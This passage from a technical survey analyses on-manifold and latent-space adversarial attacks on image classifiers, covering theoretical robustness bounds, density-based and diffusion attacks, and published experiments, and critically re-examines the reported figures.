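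At codes far from those of the training data, even a small shift may produce changes that no real image shows, because training did not shape J there. Under a standard normal distribution in high dimensions, the all-zero code has the highest density but is far from typical training codes. With 100 coordinates, for example, a code drawn from this distribution nearly always has a length between 8 and 12.

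### A limit on robustness for every classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved a result that does not depend on small shifts. They assume that the data are exactly the outputs G(z) of a generator with standard normal codes, and that the generator is smooth in the sense that

‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖)

for some increasing function ω. If the generator never stretches distances by more than a factor B, for example, then ω(t) = Bt. They define the robustness r of an image as the distance to the nearest generated image with a different predicted label. If the classifier assigns label i to a share pᵢ of the generated images, then

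P(r ≤ η) ≥ Σᵢ [ Φ(aᵢ + ω⁻¹(η)) − Φ(aᵢ) ],  aᵢ = Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a set of codes has probability Φ(a), enlarging it to include every code within a distance s gives a set with probability at least Φ(a + s), with equality only if the original set is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. The proof applies this to the set of codes that the classifier does not label i, which has probability 1 − pᵢ = Φ(aᵢ). The codes added by the enlargement all have label i, and each lies within s of a code with another label. Summing the probabilities of these added codes over the classes gives the share of codes within s of a change of label, and ω converts s into a distance between images.

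With ten equally common labels, aᵢ is 1.28. If B = 1, at least 10 × [Φ(1.78) − 0.9] ≈ 63% of images are within a distance of 0.5 of a generated image with a different predicted label. The table gives the guaranteed share for other cases, calculated from the formula.

| Equally common labels | Latent distance 0.1 | Latent distance 0.5 | Latent distance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.0% | 38.3% | 68.3% |
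| 10 | 16.5% | 62.6% | 88.7% |
| 1,000 | 28.9% | 83.5% | 97.8% |

The length of the code does not appear in the formula. A typical code with 100 coordinates has a length of about 10, so a distance of 0.5 is 5% of its length. With 10,000 coordinates, the length is about 100 and the same distance is 0.5% of it. The bound holds for every architecture and training method. It also covers pixel attacks, because an attacker who may leave the surface can still use any on-surface attack. However, Fawzi and colleagues showed that if a classifier gives every off-surface image the label of the nearest generated image, the smallest successful pixel attack is at least half as long as the smallest on-surface one.

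The bound becomes loose when the generator stretches distances a lot in some places, because ω has to cover the worst case anywhere in the latent space. In the ten-label example, raising B from 1 to 20 cuts the guaranteed share at η = 0.5 from 63% to 4.3%, and raises the η needed to guarantee a change of prediction for half the images from 0.36 to 7.3. B is likely to be large for a deep decoder that maps neighbouring codes to visibly different objects, because the decoder has to stretch the space between them. The theorem also assumes that the generator reproduces the data exactly. Fawzi and colleagues relax this assumption, and the average distance to a change of prediction can then be larger by at most the Wasserstein distance between real and generated data (the smallest average distance images must move to turn one distribution into the other).

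A bigger obstacle to reading the theorem as a proof that adversarial examples exist is that it holds for every classifier, including a perfect one. Applied to the true labels in the example with B = 1, it implies that at least 63% of images are within 0.5 of an image whose true class is different. The predicted label should change between those two images. If people would say that the classes are much farther apart than that, then the generator must have a larger B, which weakens the bound.

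The same inequality gives a more useful guarantee if a class-conditional generator always produces images of the intended class. Let the set be the codes whose images the classifier gets wrong, and let p be its probability. At least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε) of all codes then lie within a latent radius ε of an error. For a classifier with 1% error, this lower bound is 2.1% at a radius of 0.3 and 9.2% at a radius of 1, and it reaches 50% only at 2.33. The bound is exact when the errors are all the codes on one side of a flat boundary. Errors scattered through the latent space would be within reach of many more codes, so an attack can succeed far more often without contradicting the theorem.

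### Attacks that keep the true label

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, study a classifier that has learned the task imperfectly, whereas the linear theory assumes a perfect one. The true label depends on a score w\*·x, while the classifier uses the sign of ŵ·x, with weights ŵ estimated from data. They call an attack consistent if it flips the prediction without changing the true score. This is stricter than preserving the label, because the score can change without crossing zero. Their measures therefore give a lower bound on vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the ordinary robust error gives an upper bound.

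A consistent perturbation has to be perpendicular to w\*. It can only exploit ŵ⊥, the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true ones, and one of Euclidean length ε or less exists if and only if

ε ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

For an attacker who may also change the true score, ‖ŵ‖ replaces ‖ŵ⊥‖. If the inputs have d independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/d, so that a typical input has length 1, the probability that a consistent attack exists is

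2Φ( ε √d √(1 − m²) ) − 1

where m is the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w\*.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and d = 100. A classifier with m = 0.9 makes errors on 14% of clean inputs (if the true labels have no noise), and a consistent attack exists for 34% of inputs. With m = 0.99, the clean error falls to 4.5% and the share of inputs with a consistent attack falls to 11%. An unrestricted attacker can flip 68% of predictions in both cases. But in 10,000 dimensions, a consistent attack exists for 84% of inputs even at m = 0.99, because an attacker can exploit a small misalignment that is spread over many coordinates. These figures are calculated from the formula.

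Better training improves the alignment but cannot make it perfect. Vilucchio and colleagues distinguish the shortfall caused by the training method from the shortfall that even the best possible estimator has with limited data. This second shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n for n training examples but, under their assumptions, never reaches zero. If the true weights were sparse or took only a few discrete values, the best estimator could recover them exactly with enough data.

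Their latent-space model is close to probabilistic PCA. A code z determines the true label through w\*·z, but the classifier sees only x = Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix and u is independent noise. The attacker shifts z. With θ̂ for the classifier's weights and P⊥ for the projection perpendicular to w\*, a consistent latent attack exists if and only if

ε ‖P⊥Fᵀθ̂‖ ≥ |θ̂·(Fz + u)|

The matrix Fᵀ removes any part of θ̂ that responds to directions the decoder cannot produce, so no latent shift can exploit that part. The noise still acts on it, which makes the right-hand side larger for a typical input and an attack less likely to exist. A model with more observed features than code coordinates can therefore have much of its weight in directions that a latent attacker cannot use.

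A similar condition should hold locally for a curved decoder if J replaces F. The attacker needs a shift in the code that changes the classifier's score but is perpendicular to the true score's gradient. Such a shift exists unless the gradients of the two scores with respect to the code are parallel. This extension is an inference from the linear result. Nobody can compute the true score's gradient for photographs.

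Vilucchio and colleagues found that, with optimally tuned robust training, adding features lowered the share of inputs misclassified under a consistent attack. The share that started out correctly classified and became misclassified stayed roughly constant or rose slightly. Both trends reverse when the number of features becomes extremely large. The clean error then approaches 50%, and the second share falls only because the attacker has fewer correct predictions to overturn. Simulations with 500 latent dimensions matched the formulas for moderate numbers of features, and a two-layer neural network trained on the same kind of data showed the same qualitative trends.

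### Attacks written as densities

So far the attacker's distribution has been a by-product of a search that finds one shift for each code. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, write down the distribution first and then sample from it. For an original image x₀ and a target label t, they define

p_adv(x | x₀, t) ∝ p_vic(x | t) · p_dis(x | x₀)

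The victim term p_vic ∝ exp(−c f(x, t)) is large where the classifier assigns label t, because the loss f falls as the classifier's output approaches that label. The distance term p_dis is large for images that resemble the original. An image is a likely sample only if both terms are reasonably large.

The definition comes from an older way of posing the attack, which minimises c₁D(x₀, x) + c f(x, t) for some distance D. Taking the exponential of minus this sum turns it into a product. If D is the squared Euclidean distance, the distance term is

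exp(−c₁‖x − x₀‖²)

This is a Gaussian centred on x₀ with variance 1/(2c₁) in every pixel. With c₁ = 50 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the standard deviation is 0.1. A typical 784-pixel sample then lies at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from x₀, even though x₀ has the highest density. Without the victim term, an optimiser would return x₀, while a sampler would return x₀ with visible noise.

The Gaussian treats all pixel changes of the same size as equally harmless, whether they add grain or turn a 1 into a 7. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a generative model fitted around x₀. They either train the model on copies of x₀ altered in ways they judge to preserve its meaning, or fine-tune a pretrained model on x₀ alone. A rotated digit can then have a high density even though many of its pixels have changed. The attack preserves the image's meaning only as well as this model does, and the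 user decides what counts as the same meaning by choosing the alterations.

### How the weight and the noise affect the samples

To sample from p_adv, Zhang and colleagues use Langevin dynamics, which combines gradient descent with random noise:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − (s²/2) ∇E(xₖ) + s nₖ

E is minus the logarithm of the unnormalised density, nₖ is fresh standard normal noise, and s is the noise level. The gradient moves the image towards high density, and the noise keeps it from settling at the peak. If the steps are small and the run is long, the images follow p_adv.

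The weight c mainly moves the distribution if the loss is close to linear near x₀. Let h be the gradient of f, and approximate the distance term by a Gaussian with covariance C. The product is then a Gaussian with the same covariance C and its mean at

x₀ − c C h

Where f is linear, doubling c doubles the displacement of the mean without changing the spread. If f is curved, with matrix of second derivatives H, the covariance becomes (C⁻¹ + cH)⁻¹, so a larger c narrows the distribution in directions where f curves upwards. For a distance term based on a smooth decoder, C is roughly JJᵀ + σ²I when the codes have unit covariance. Apart from the effect of the decoder noise, the mean then moves along −JJᵀh, the direction of the small latent attack. For a pixel-space Gaussian, C is proportional to the identity, so the mean moves in the direction of a pixel attack.

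Because the step size scales with the noise level s, s affects the final spread only through the error from taking steps of finite size. For a Gaussian target with variance v, the images have variance v/(1 − s²/(4v)), which is 2.6% too large at s² = 0.1v and 33% too large at s² = v. At s² = 4v or above, the process does not converge. Reducing the noise but keeping the gradient step unchanged gives samples from a different, narrower distribution, which shrinks towards the highest-density image as the noise goes to zero.

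Diffusion models already have a noise schedule, so Zhang and colleagues spread the victim term over the T denoising steps. They prove that each modified step is approximately a Gaussian with the usual covariance Σ and a mean shifted by −(c/T)Σ∇f. They evaluate the loss on the model's current estimate of the finished image. As in the single-Gaussian case, c changes the mean of each step but not its covariance, although over many steps these shifts can still change how spread out the images are.

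A sample from p_adv can fail to fool the classifier, and Zhang and colleagues discard such failures in their experiments on handwritten digits. Their loss in these experiments is the amount by which the highest score among the other labels exceeds the target label's score, cut off at zero. This loss is zero for every success, so the victim term is constant across successes. If the sampler works perfectly, the remaining images therefore follow p_dis restricted to the region where the classifier outputs the target label, whatever the value of c. The weight c only affects how many samples the attacker discards. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues use cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in the target label, so a higher c still favours confident mistakes.

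### Experiments with one original image

For MNIST, Zhang and colleagues trained an energy-based model (a neural network that outputs E directly) on shifted, rotated and smoothly distorted copies of each original digit. They attacked an adversarially trained classifier, using 20 digits from every class and targeting each of the nine other labels, for a total of 1,800 adversarial images per method. They tuned every method so that about 90% of its images kept their original meaning, and five annotators then identified the digits.

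| | PGD | Gaussian distance term | Generative distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators name the original digit | 88.4% | 89.3% | 92.6% |
| Attacked classifier | 25.3% | 30.2% | 100% |
| Same architecture, ordinary training | 15.1% | 17.4% | 61.4% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 10.2% | 10.9% | 24.3% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 7.2% | 8.8% | 18.5% |
| Certified defence | 10.7% | 12.3% | 39.2% |

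The 100% results from discarding failures, so it is uninformative about the distribution. The figures for the other classifiers are more informative because nobody filtered the images against them. But the generative method also selected among its successes, keeping the images that an auxiliary classifier most confidently assigned to the original digit, and then those with the lowest energy. The comparison with the Gaussian therefore measures the combined effect of the distance term and the selection procedure.

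For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a diffusion model on each of 1,000 photographs without people and attacked the classifier ResNet50. Any wrong label counted as a success. Annotators saw the original and the altered photograph for 10 seconds and had to pick the altered one. A score of 50% would mean they were guessing. For comparison, the table includes NCF, an attack that changes an image's colours.

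| | c = 5 | c = 10 | c = 20 | NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.5% | 88.4% | 91.3% | 94.2% |
| Average over eight other classifiers | 51.6% | 55.9% | 59.6% | 66.2% |
| Annotators pick the wrong photograph | 31.2% | 28.3% | 25.4% | 2.6% |

Raising c made the attack more successful and easier to spot, as expected if the samples move farther from the original. NCF transferred better, but people almost always noticed it. At c = 5, annotators still found the altered photograph about seven times in ten, so the paper's description, "minimally detectable", is too strong. Unlike the MNIST annotators, the ImageNet annotators judged which photograph looked altered, not what it showed, so the success rates could include images whose true label had changed.

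### From one image to a concept

Training or fine-tuning a model around one image gives a narrow distance term, which may barely overlap with the region where the classifier outputs the target. *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) widens this term by fitting the model to many images of the same thing, such as a particular corgi in different poses and places. The attacker then needs to preserve only the dog's identity rather than a specific photograph.

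They support this with a theorem about distance terms of the form q ∝ exp(−βD(x, μ)), where a smaller β means a wider distribution around the centre μ. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_vic ‖ q) changes with β at the rate

E_vic[D] − E_q[D]

Widening q therefore brings it closer to the victim term as long as images drawn from p_vic lie farther from μ, on average, than images drawn from q. This condition is plausible when the target class is unrelated to the original. However, the theorem covers only changes in width within one family of distributions with a fixed centre, while adding photographs of a dog also changes the distribution's shape.

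Zhang and colleagues then estimated the change in divergence for 26 concepts and 30 target labels. The average was negative for every concept, ranging from about −219 to −12,402, which supports the idea. For four concepts, the reported spread across target labels was larger than the magnitude of the average. The estimates use KL(p_dis ‖ p_vic), the reverse of the divergence in the theorem. The two directions can behave quite differently, so the estimates are separate evidence rather than a test of the theorem.

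The attack experiments used DreamBooth, a dataset with a handful of photographs of each object, plus 30 more images per concept made with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. Each method produced one image for every pair of concept and target label, 780 in total. The concept attack drew 10 candidates for each pair and kept the one for which ResNet50 ranked the target highest. Ties went to the image with either the lowest ResNet50 confidence in the target (the conservative rule) or the highest (the aggressive rule). DiffAttack, one of the comparison methods, applies the classifier's gradient in the latent space of a diffusion model.

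| | DiffAttack | Single image | Concept, conservative | Concept, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target ranked first by ResNet50 | 84.2% | 59.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Target in the top five, eight other classifiers | 1.8–8.3% | 1.4–4.0% | 0.8–3.9% | 3.7–11.5% |
| Similarity score in a user study | 0.758 | 0.804 | 0.965 | 0.881 |
| Similarity score from CLIP | 0.809 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| Image quality (HyperIQA; clean images 0.726) | 0.555 | 0.668 | 0.695 | 0.681 |

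The concept attack nearly always fooled the classifier it was built against but rarely fooled others, even under the lenient top-five criterion. Zhang and colleagues state that it beats the other methods on similarity and quality. The user study and the quality scores support this, but the single-image attack scored higher with CLIP, a model that compares images by content. That may be because CLIP compared each result with one original photograph, while the concept attack can change the pose and background.

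An ablation separates the effect of the wider distribution from that of drawing more candidates. With a single draw, the success rate on ResNet50 was 26.0% when the model had seen one image and 81.4% when it had seen 30, so the wider distribution accounts for most of the gain. Ten draws raised these rates to 59.2% and 97.8%. If every pair of image and target had a 26% chance of success on each draw, ten draws would have succeeded about 95% of the time. The observed 59.2% suggests that some pairs have almost no overlap between the two terms, so more sampling helps little for those pairs.

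Transfer also depends on which successful candidate is chosen. Under the conservative rule, increasing the number of draws from one to ten lowered the concept attack's transfer to the classifier DenseNet161 from 53.1% to 41.0%, where a transfer counted as successful if the target was among the top 100 of 1,000 labels. With more candidates, the chosen image was more likely to be one that only just fooled ResNet50, and an image that close to one classifier's boundary is less likely to fool another.

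## Experiments that search or sample a trained generator's latent space

An experimenter can test whether an attack stays on the data manifold only if they know where the manifold is, as Stutz and colleagues do for their synthetic letters.

### Letters with a known manifold

Their dataset, FONTS, contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates each letter and outputs a 28 × 28 pixel image. The latent code consists of the six transformation parameters, the typeface and the letter, and the program is the decoder. Since the program is differentiable, an attacker can backpropagate the classifier's gradient to the latent code without training a generator.

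Stutz and colleagues also used two datasets of real images, EMNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and approximated the manifold with one VAE-GAN per class. They attacked small convolutional networks trained on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each training-set size. The latent attack took up to 40 gradient steps from each of several random starting points and moved each code coordinate by at most 0.3.

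The attack found adversarial examples on all three datasets, although they were much harder to find than pixel-space ones. On FONTS they look like slightly tilted, stretched or shifted versions of the original letter, so there is little doubt about the true label. On the real datasets, the changes included removing the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover. FONTS provides the clearest evidence that on-manifold adversarial examples exist, because the result there doesn't depend on how well a generator has learned the data.

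### How far pixel attacks are from the manifold

On FONTS, where the projection back onto the manifold varied only the six transformation parameters, pixel attacks left the manifold nearly at a right angle. Stutz and colleagues found the same on EMNIST, where they projected onto an approximate manifold, the flat subspace through the original image and 50 nearest neighbours from the data. The latent attack's examples were clearly closer to this subspace than the pixel attack's.

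The right angle between pixel attacks and the manifold is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any direction in pixel space is nearly perpendicular to a low-dimensional surface. On average, 6/784 (0.8%) of the squared length of a random perturbation to a 784-pixel image lies along the six transformation directions of FONTS, so its distance from the manifold would be about 99.6% of its length. For the 50-dimensional EMNIST subspace, the distance would be about 97% of the length. These figures are calculated from the dimensions alone. The measurements show that pixel attacks make little use of the directions in which real data vary, but random noise would give much the same distances.

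Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why pixel attacks leave the manifold at a right angle. If training has made the loss constant along the manifold near an image, its gradient has no component along the manifold, so a gradient-based pixel attack first moves perpendicular to it. But a latent attack would then have no gradient to follow and could not raise the loss nearby. The assumption can therefore hold only approximately, and it must fail for the images on which the latent attack succeeds.

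### Latent robustness and clean accuracy

Networks trained on more images made fewer errors on clean test data, and the latent attack succeeded against them less often. This relationship was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generator's images were less realistic. Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness to on-manifold attacks is essentially generalisation, the ability to classify new data correctly. An on-manifold adversarial example is an image that the data distribution could have produced, so a network that misclassifies it has made an ordinary test error on an image that happened not to be in the random test set.

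The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with the amount of training data, except against adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues take this as evidence that better accuracy does not make a network less robust. But against fully connected networks the rate stayed near 100% at every training-set size, so it had almost no room to rise, and a smaller pixel radius would have been a better test.

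If on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors waiting to happen, training on them should improve clean accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this by replacing each training image with dec(z + Δz), where Δz is the shift that most increases the network's current loss. The results depended on the decoder:

| Data | Decoder | Effect on clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FONTS | True program | Large gain, especially with few training images |
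| FONTS | Learned VAE-GAN | Most of the gain remains |
| EMNIST | Learned VAE-GAN | Smaller but still significant gain |
| Fashion-MNIST | Learned VAE-GAN | Little or no gain |

They plot the gains as curves without giving figures for their size. On EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they recovered the gain without a generator by searching for the worst small rotation, shear, scaling or shift of each training image.

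The learned generators may have had an unfair advantage. The paper describes one VAE-GAN per class, whatever the size of the classifier's training set. A classifier trained on 250 images could then have learned from a generator trained on many thousands, and some of its improvement could come from this extra data. In a control experiment, training on random latent shifts, which use the same decoder, was not effective, so the search for difficult images also seems to matter.

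The examples are also specific to the network under attack. When Stutz and colleagues made adversarial images against one network and tested them on another, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST could fall from 80% or more to 10% or less. Different networks make errors in different places on the same data manifold, so the attacker's distribution changes with the target.

### Attacks along the main directions of the data

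Xiao and colleagues also tested their input-space attack, which needs no generator, on photographs. For each class, they computed the eigenvectors of the training images' covariance. The attacker then added the combination of the top k eigenvectors that most raised the classifier's loss, within a Euclidean pixel radius. The attacker starts from the original image instead of its reconstruction, so the base distribution is the real data and the shift causes the entire drop in accuracy. For comparison, they ran the same attack with the bottom k eigenvectors, along which the data hardly vary.

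The target was a Wide-ResNet-28, a common image classifier, with 92.14% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. An attack along all 3,072 available directions cut its accuracy to 5.27%. Attacks restricted to about a sixth of those directions were also strong, cutting accuracy to 12% with the top 500 and 22% with the bottom 500.

This result fits the linear Gaussian theory poorly. In that model, an attack with a fixed pixel radius does the most damage along low-variance directions, but here attacks along high-variance directions did slightly more damage. A likely reason is that the theory's loss measures how improbable an input is, while a neural classifier's loss depends on which features the network has learned to use. If the network has learned mostly from high-variance features, an attack on those features should be effective. The experiment does not rule out that pixel attacks mostly leave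 the manifold, since a full attack can combine all 3,072 directions.

For an adversarially trained network, Xiao and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 58.74% with the bottom 1,000 directions and 66.43% with the top 1,000. These accuracies would make the bottom directions more damaging, but they conclude the opposite. The caption of the corresponding plot calls the quantity "robust test error". If the two numbers are errors, the top directions are more damaging, which matches their conclusion.

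However, neither reading agrees with the 73.22% accuracy that the paper reports for the same network under an unrestricted attack. An unrestricted attack can use every perturbation available to a restricted one of the same radius, so accuracy under the restricted attack should be 73.22% or higher, unless the search fails. The restricted attacks may have used a larger radius, or one of the numbers may be wrong. This doesn't affect the result for the ordinary network, but we can't tell from these figures which directions are worse for an adversarially trained one.

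The term "on-manifold" also applies only loosely here. Adding a combination of 500 eigenvectors to a photograph of a ship changes it only along the directions in which ships vary most, but most such combinations do not produce another plausible ship. The eigenvectors span a flat space that contains far more than real images.

### Random noise that preserves the prior

The attacks so far search for a harmful shift. To find out how much the search contributes, it helps to know what random shifts of a similar size do. Adding Gaussian noise directly to a code is a poor comparison, because it makes codes longer than those the generator saw in training. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, correct for this by shrinking the result:

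z′ = (z + t·n) / √(1 + t²)

Here n is standard normal noise and t is the noise level. If z is standard normal, the numerator has variance 1 + t² in each coordinate, and the division brings it back to 1, so the noisy codes follow the same prior as the original ones. As t grows from zero, z′ moves away from z and approaches an independent draw. The correlation between z and z′ is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.89 at t = 0.5 and 0.71 at t = 1.

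Their "latent noise accuracy" is the share of noisy versions of one image that the classifier still labels correctly. For one face that was difficult for an ordinary classifier, that classifier's latent noise accuracy was 82.5% at t = 0.5, compared with 92.0% for a classifier trained on noisy pixels.

However, latent noise accuracy averaged over codes drawn from the prior cannot depend on t, because the noisy codes have the same distribution as the original ones. Their decoded images therefore have the same distribution too, and the average equals the accuracy on freshly generated images. Random noise that preserves the prior can make individual predictions unstable, but it does not expose the classifier to a new distribution of images.

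### Searched shifts compared with random ones

Buzhinsky and colleagues then replaced the random noise with a gradient search. They divided the code by the same factor, √(1 + t²), and searched around the result for a harmful shift. They measured a shift by its length divided by √q, where q is the number of code coordinates, so a typical code has length 1 on this scale.

Each class had its own generator. For MNIST, this was a type of GAN with 64 code coordinates, and for CelebA faces and LSUN scenes, it was an autoencoder called PIONEER with 511. The classifiers had to distinguish male from female faces and bedrooms from churches. The table compares an ordinary classifier with one trained on images with visible Gaussian noise. The latent attacks use t = 0.5.

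| | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, noise-trained | LSUN, ordinary | LSUN, noise-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real images | 97.5% | 96.8% | 98.0% | 93.5% |
| Accuracy on reconstructed images | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Accuracy on generated images | 98.2% | 97.1% | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Robust accuracy, reconstructed, latent radius 0.1 | 32.8% | 31.5% | 47.3% | 36.7% |
| Robust accuracy, generated, latent radius 0.1 | 14.7% | 10.7% | 24.3% | 5.2% |
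| Average smallest harmful pixel change (scaled) | 0.0041 | 0.0143 | 0.0031 | 0.0167 |
| Average smallest harmful latent shift, reconstructed (scaled) | 0.0972 | 0.0957 | 0.1062 | 0.0976 |

The second and third rows are control runs with no latent shift. In these runs, replacing real images with the generator's output changed accuracy by only a few points, and generated images were slightly easier to classify than real ones. Nearly all of the loss of accuracy under attack therefore comes from the shrinking and the searched shift.

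The search lowers accuracy far more than random noise does, even though it moves the code less. At t = 0.5, random noise moves a typical code by about 0.46 on the common scale, and the ordinary CelebA classifier still labels about 98% of generated images correctly on average. The attack moves a code by at most about 0.21, including the shrinking, and cuts accuracy to 14.7%.

The difference comes from the number of dimensions. In unscaled units, the random part of the move has a length of about 10, but it is spread over 511 coordinates and typically contributes only 0.45 in any one direction. The attack can put its whole shift, up to 2.26, into the most harmful direction it finds. These lengths are calculated from the formula and the number of coordinates.

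Sampling new codes can also make a classifier look much more fragile than encoding real images does. On CelebA, without an attack, the ordinary classifier was slightly less accurate on generated faces than on reconstructed ones, but under attack it was less than half as accurate on them. Buzhinsky and colleagues attribute this to the lower quality of the generated images, which might make the classifier less confident. Accuracy without an attack would not reveal lower confidence, because a prediction can be correct by a narrow margin.

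The noise-trained classifiers were three to five times harder to fool in pixel space, but no harder to fool in latent space. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that latent robustness correlated with accuracy on clean images, but not with pixel robustness, across five classifiers each for CelebA and LSUN. This agrees with what Stutz and colleagues found with different generators. On MNIST, the two kinds of robustness were correlated. Five classifiers are a small sample, and a gradient search that misses the smallest harmful shift makes a classifier look more robust than it is.

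### What the search does to the codes

The noise rule preserves the prior because the noise restores the length that shrinking removes, but a short adversarial shift does not restore that length. At t = 0.5, shrinking reduces the length of a typical PIONEER code from about 22.6 to 20.2. The lengths of standard normal codes with 511 coordinates have a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so the prior almost never produces codes as short as the attack's, even though the attack's codes have a higher density under the prior than typical codes do.

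PIONEER was also trained only on codes of one fixed length, so the shrunken codes lie outside its training data. About half of the smallest harmful shifts on CelebA at t = 0.5 produced visible artefacts. Unfamiliar code lengths can't be the only cause, because the images looked better at t = 1, where the codes shrink more. Buzhinsky and colleagues observed that shrinking moves faces towards an average face for the class, and such faces may be easier for the decoder to generate well.

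On MNIST, the classifiers were accurate enough that only large shifts fooled them. These shifts gave the codes much larger norms and moved them into regions where the generator had not been trained. A classifier that makes few mistakes in the region the generator has learned can therefore cause both a low success rate at a small radius and bizarre images at a large one.

### Learning a distribution of perturbations

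A latent search has to start again for each image. Bose, Cianflone and Hamilton (2019), in *Generalizable Adversarial Attacks with Latent Variable Perturbation Modeling*, train a network to do the work in advance. An encoder maps an image x to a normal distribution over codes, the attacker draws a code z, and a decoder turns it into a perturbation that the attacker adds to the image:

x_adv = x + δ(z),  z ~ N( μ(x), σ(x)² )

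This decoder learns to produce perturbations rather than images. Training rewards perturbations that fool the classifier and penalises their size, while a KL term keeps the codes near a standard normal prior. The printed objective subtracts both penalties, which would reward large perturbations if taken literally, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear. The attack has no latent radius, and nothing keeps its output on the data manifold. Its base distribution is the real data, since the perturbation is applied to the original image rather than to a reconstruction.

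The attack fooled a VGG16 image classifier on 92% of the CIFAR-10 training images and, without further optimisation, on 81% of test images not used to train the attacking network. A version without random codes fooled it on 97% of the training images and 67% of the test images, so sampling made the attack slightly weaker on training images but helped it generalise.

Bose and colleagues also retried the attack on the test images that had survived the first attempt, drawing up to 100 new latent codes for each. They succeeded on 71% of these images, which would bring the total success rate to about 94%. If each draw had a 3% chance of fooling the classifier on a given image, at least one of 100 draws would succeed about 95% of the time. Most of the remaining images therefore probably had a lower chance per draw, and the learned distribution contained almost no successful perturbations for them.

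Resampling until success restricts the learned distribution to perturbations that fool this classifier, as discarding failures does in the density-based attacks. The success rates are reported without typical perturbation sizes, so it is unclear how the attack would compare with PGD at the same pixel radius.

Bose and colleagues applied the same design to text, where the decoder shifts the numerical representation of each word and the attacker substitutes the nearest real word. This substitution makes the set of outputs discrete, so two different latent codes can produce the same text. On film reviews, the attack changed the classifier's label for 61% of test reviews while changing at most 15% of the words.

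### Changing the decoder instead of the code

Wang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models*, modify the decoder instead of the latent codes. In their setup, a VAE compresses images before a classifier receives them, and an attacker can replace the decoder. The attacker takes an ordinary decoder and trains it further to produce outputs that the classifier gets wrong but that stay close to the original images. Because the attacker doesn't change the encoder, the latent shift is zero for every input, and the codes have exactly the distribution that the unmodified encoder gives them.

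The codes had 10 coordinates for MNIST and 128 for CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested 1,000 images from each dataset, choosing only those that the classifier labelled correctly both before and after an unperturbed reconstruction. This excludes errors caused by the VAE's blur alone, but it also leaves out the images that are hardest to classify.

When the attacker had full access to the classifier, decoders trained to make it output one chosen wrong label succeeded 97.6% of the time on average on MNIST and 99.6% on CIFAR-10. When the attacker had to train against a substitute classifier, the averages fell to 38.2% and 58.6%. Hiding the encoder made little difference, because the attacker could query it and adjust the decoder to its codes.

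The outputs were rather far from the originals. With full access, the average Euclidean pixel distance was 3.99 on MNIST and 4.78 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.91 and 0.16 for an attack that searches for a small perturbation of each image separately. Some of this distance is probably reconstruction error, since the CIFAR-10 images were blurry. Generating an image took a fraction of a millisecond, while the search took about a minute.

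All the malicious outputs lie on a surface with no more dimensions than the code, as the honest ones do, but the two surfaces are different. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could also create entirely new adversarial images by decoding codes drawn from the prior. Their experiments use only encodings of real test images, so the success rates do not show how well this would work. They also do not test attacks that move the codes as well. Codes far from any encoded training image could decode to images that fool the classifier less reliably or no longer resemble a digit.

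### Pretrained generators and deliberate departures

The experiments above mostly use small generators trained for one dataset. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses Stable Diffusion's pretrained VAE, so the attacker doesn't need to train a generator but loses the safeguard of a separate generator for each class. The method also smooths the latent code. This limits which shifts the search can use, so it can change the distribution of adversarial examples even at the same latent radius.

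Other recent work, on latent geometric chords (2026), deliberately leaves the decoder's surface. A chord is a straight line between two points on a curve or surface, and if the surface is curved, the points along the chord generally lie off it. For example, with the decoder G(z) = (cos z, sin z), the midpoint between the outputs for z = 0 and z = 1 is 0.12 inside the circle, and no code decodes to it. An attack that allows such points can produce inputs that the generator cannot, so attacks that use a latent space do not always produce on-manifold data.

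### Comparing radii across experiments

Two latent radii of 0.3 can differ by a factor of eight in Euclidean length because papers define the radius differently. Stutz and colleagues use 0.3 as a limit on each coordinate in their main experiments and as a Euclidean limit in others. Buzhinsky and colleagues use 0.3 on MNIST as a limit on Euclidean length divided by √q. The table converts these settings to Euclidean length.

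| Latent radius as stated | Code coordinates | Largest Euclidean shift | Share of typical code length √q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 per coordinate | 10 | 0.95 | 30% |
| 0.3 Euclidean | 10 | 0.30 | 9% |
| 0.3 after dividing by √q | 64 | 2.40 | 30% |
| 0.1 after dividing by √q | 511 | 2.26 | 10% |

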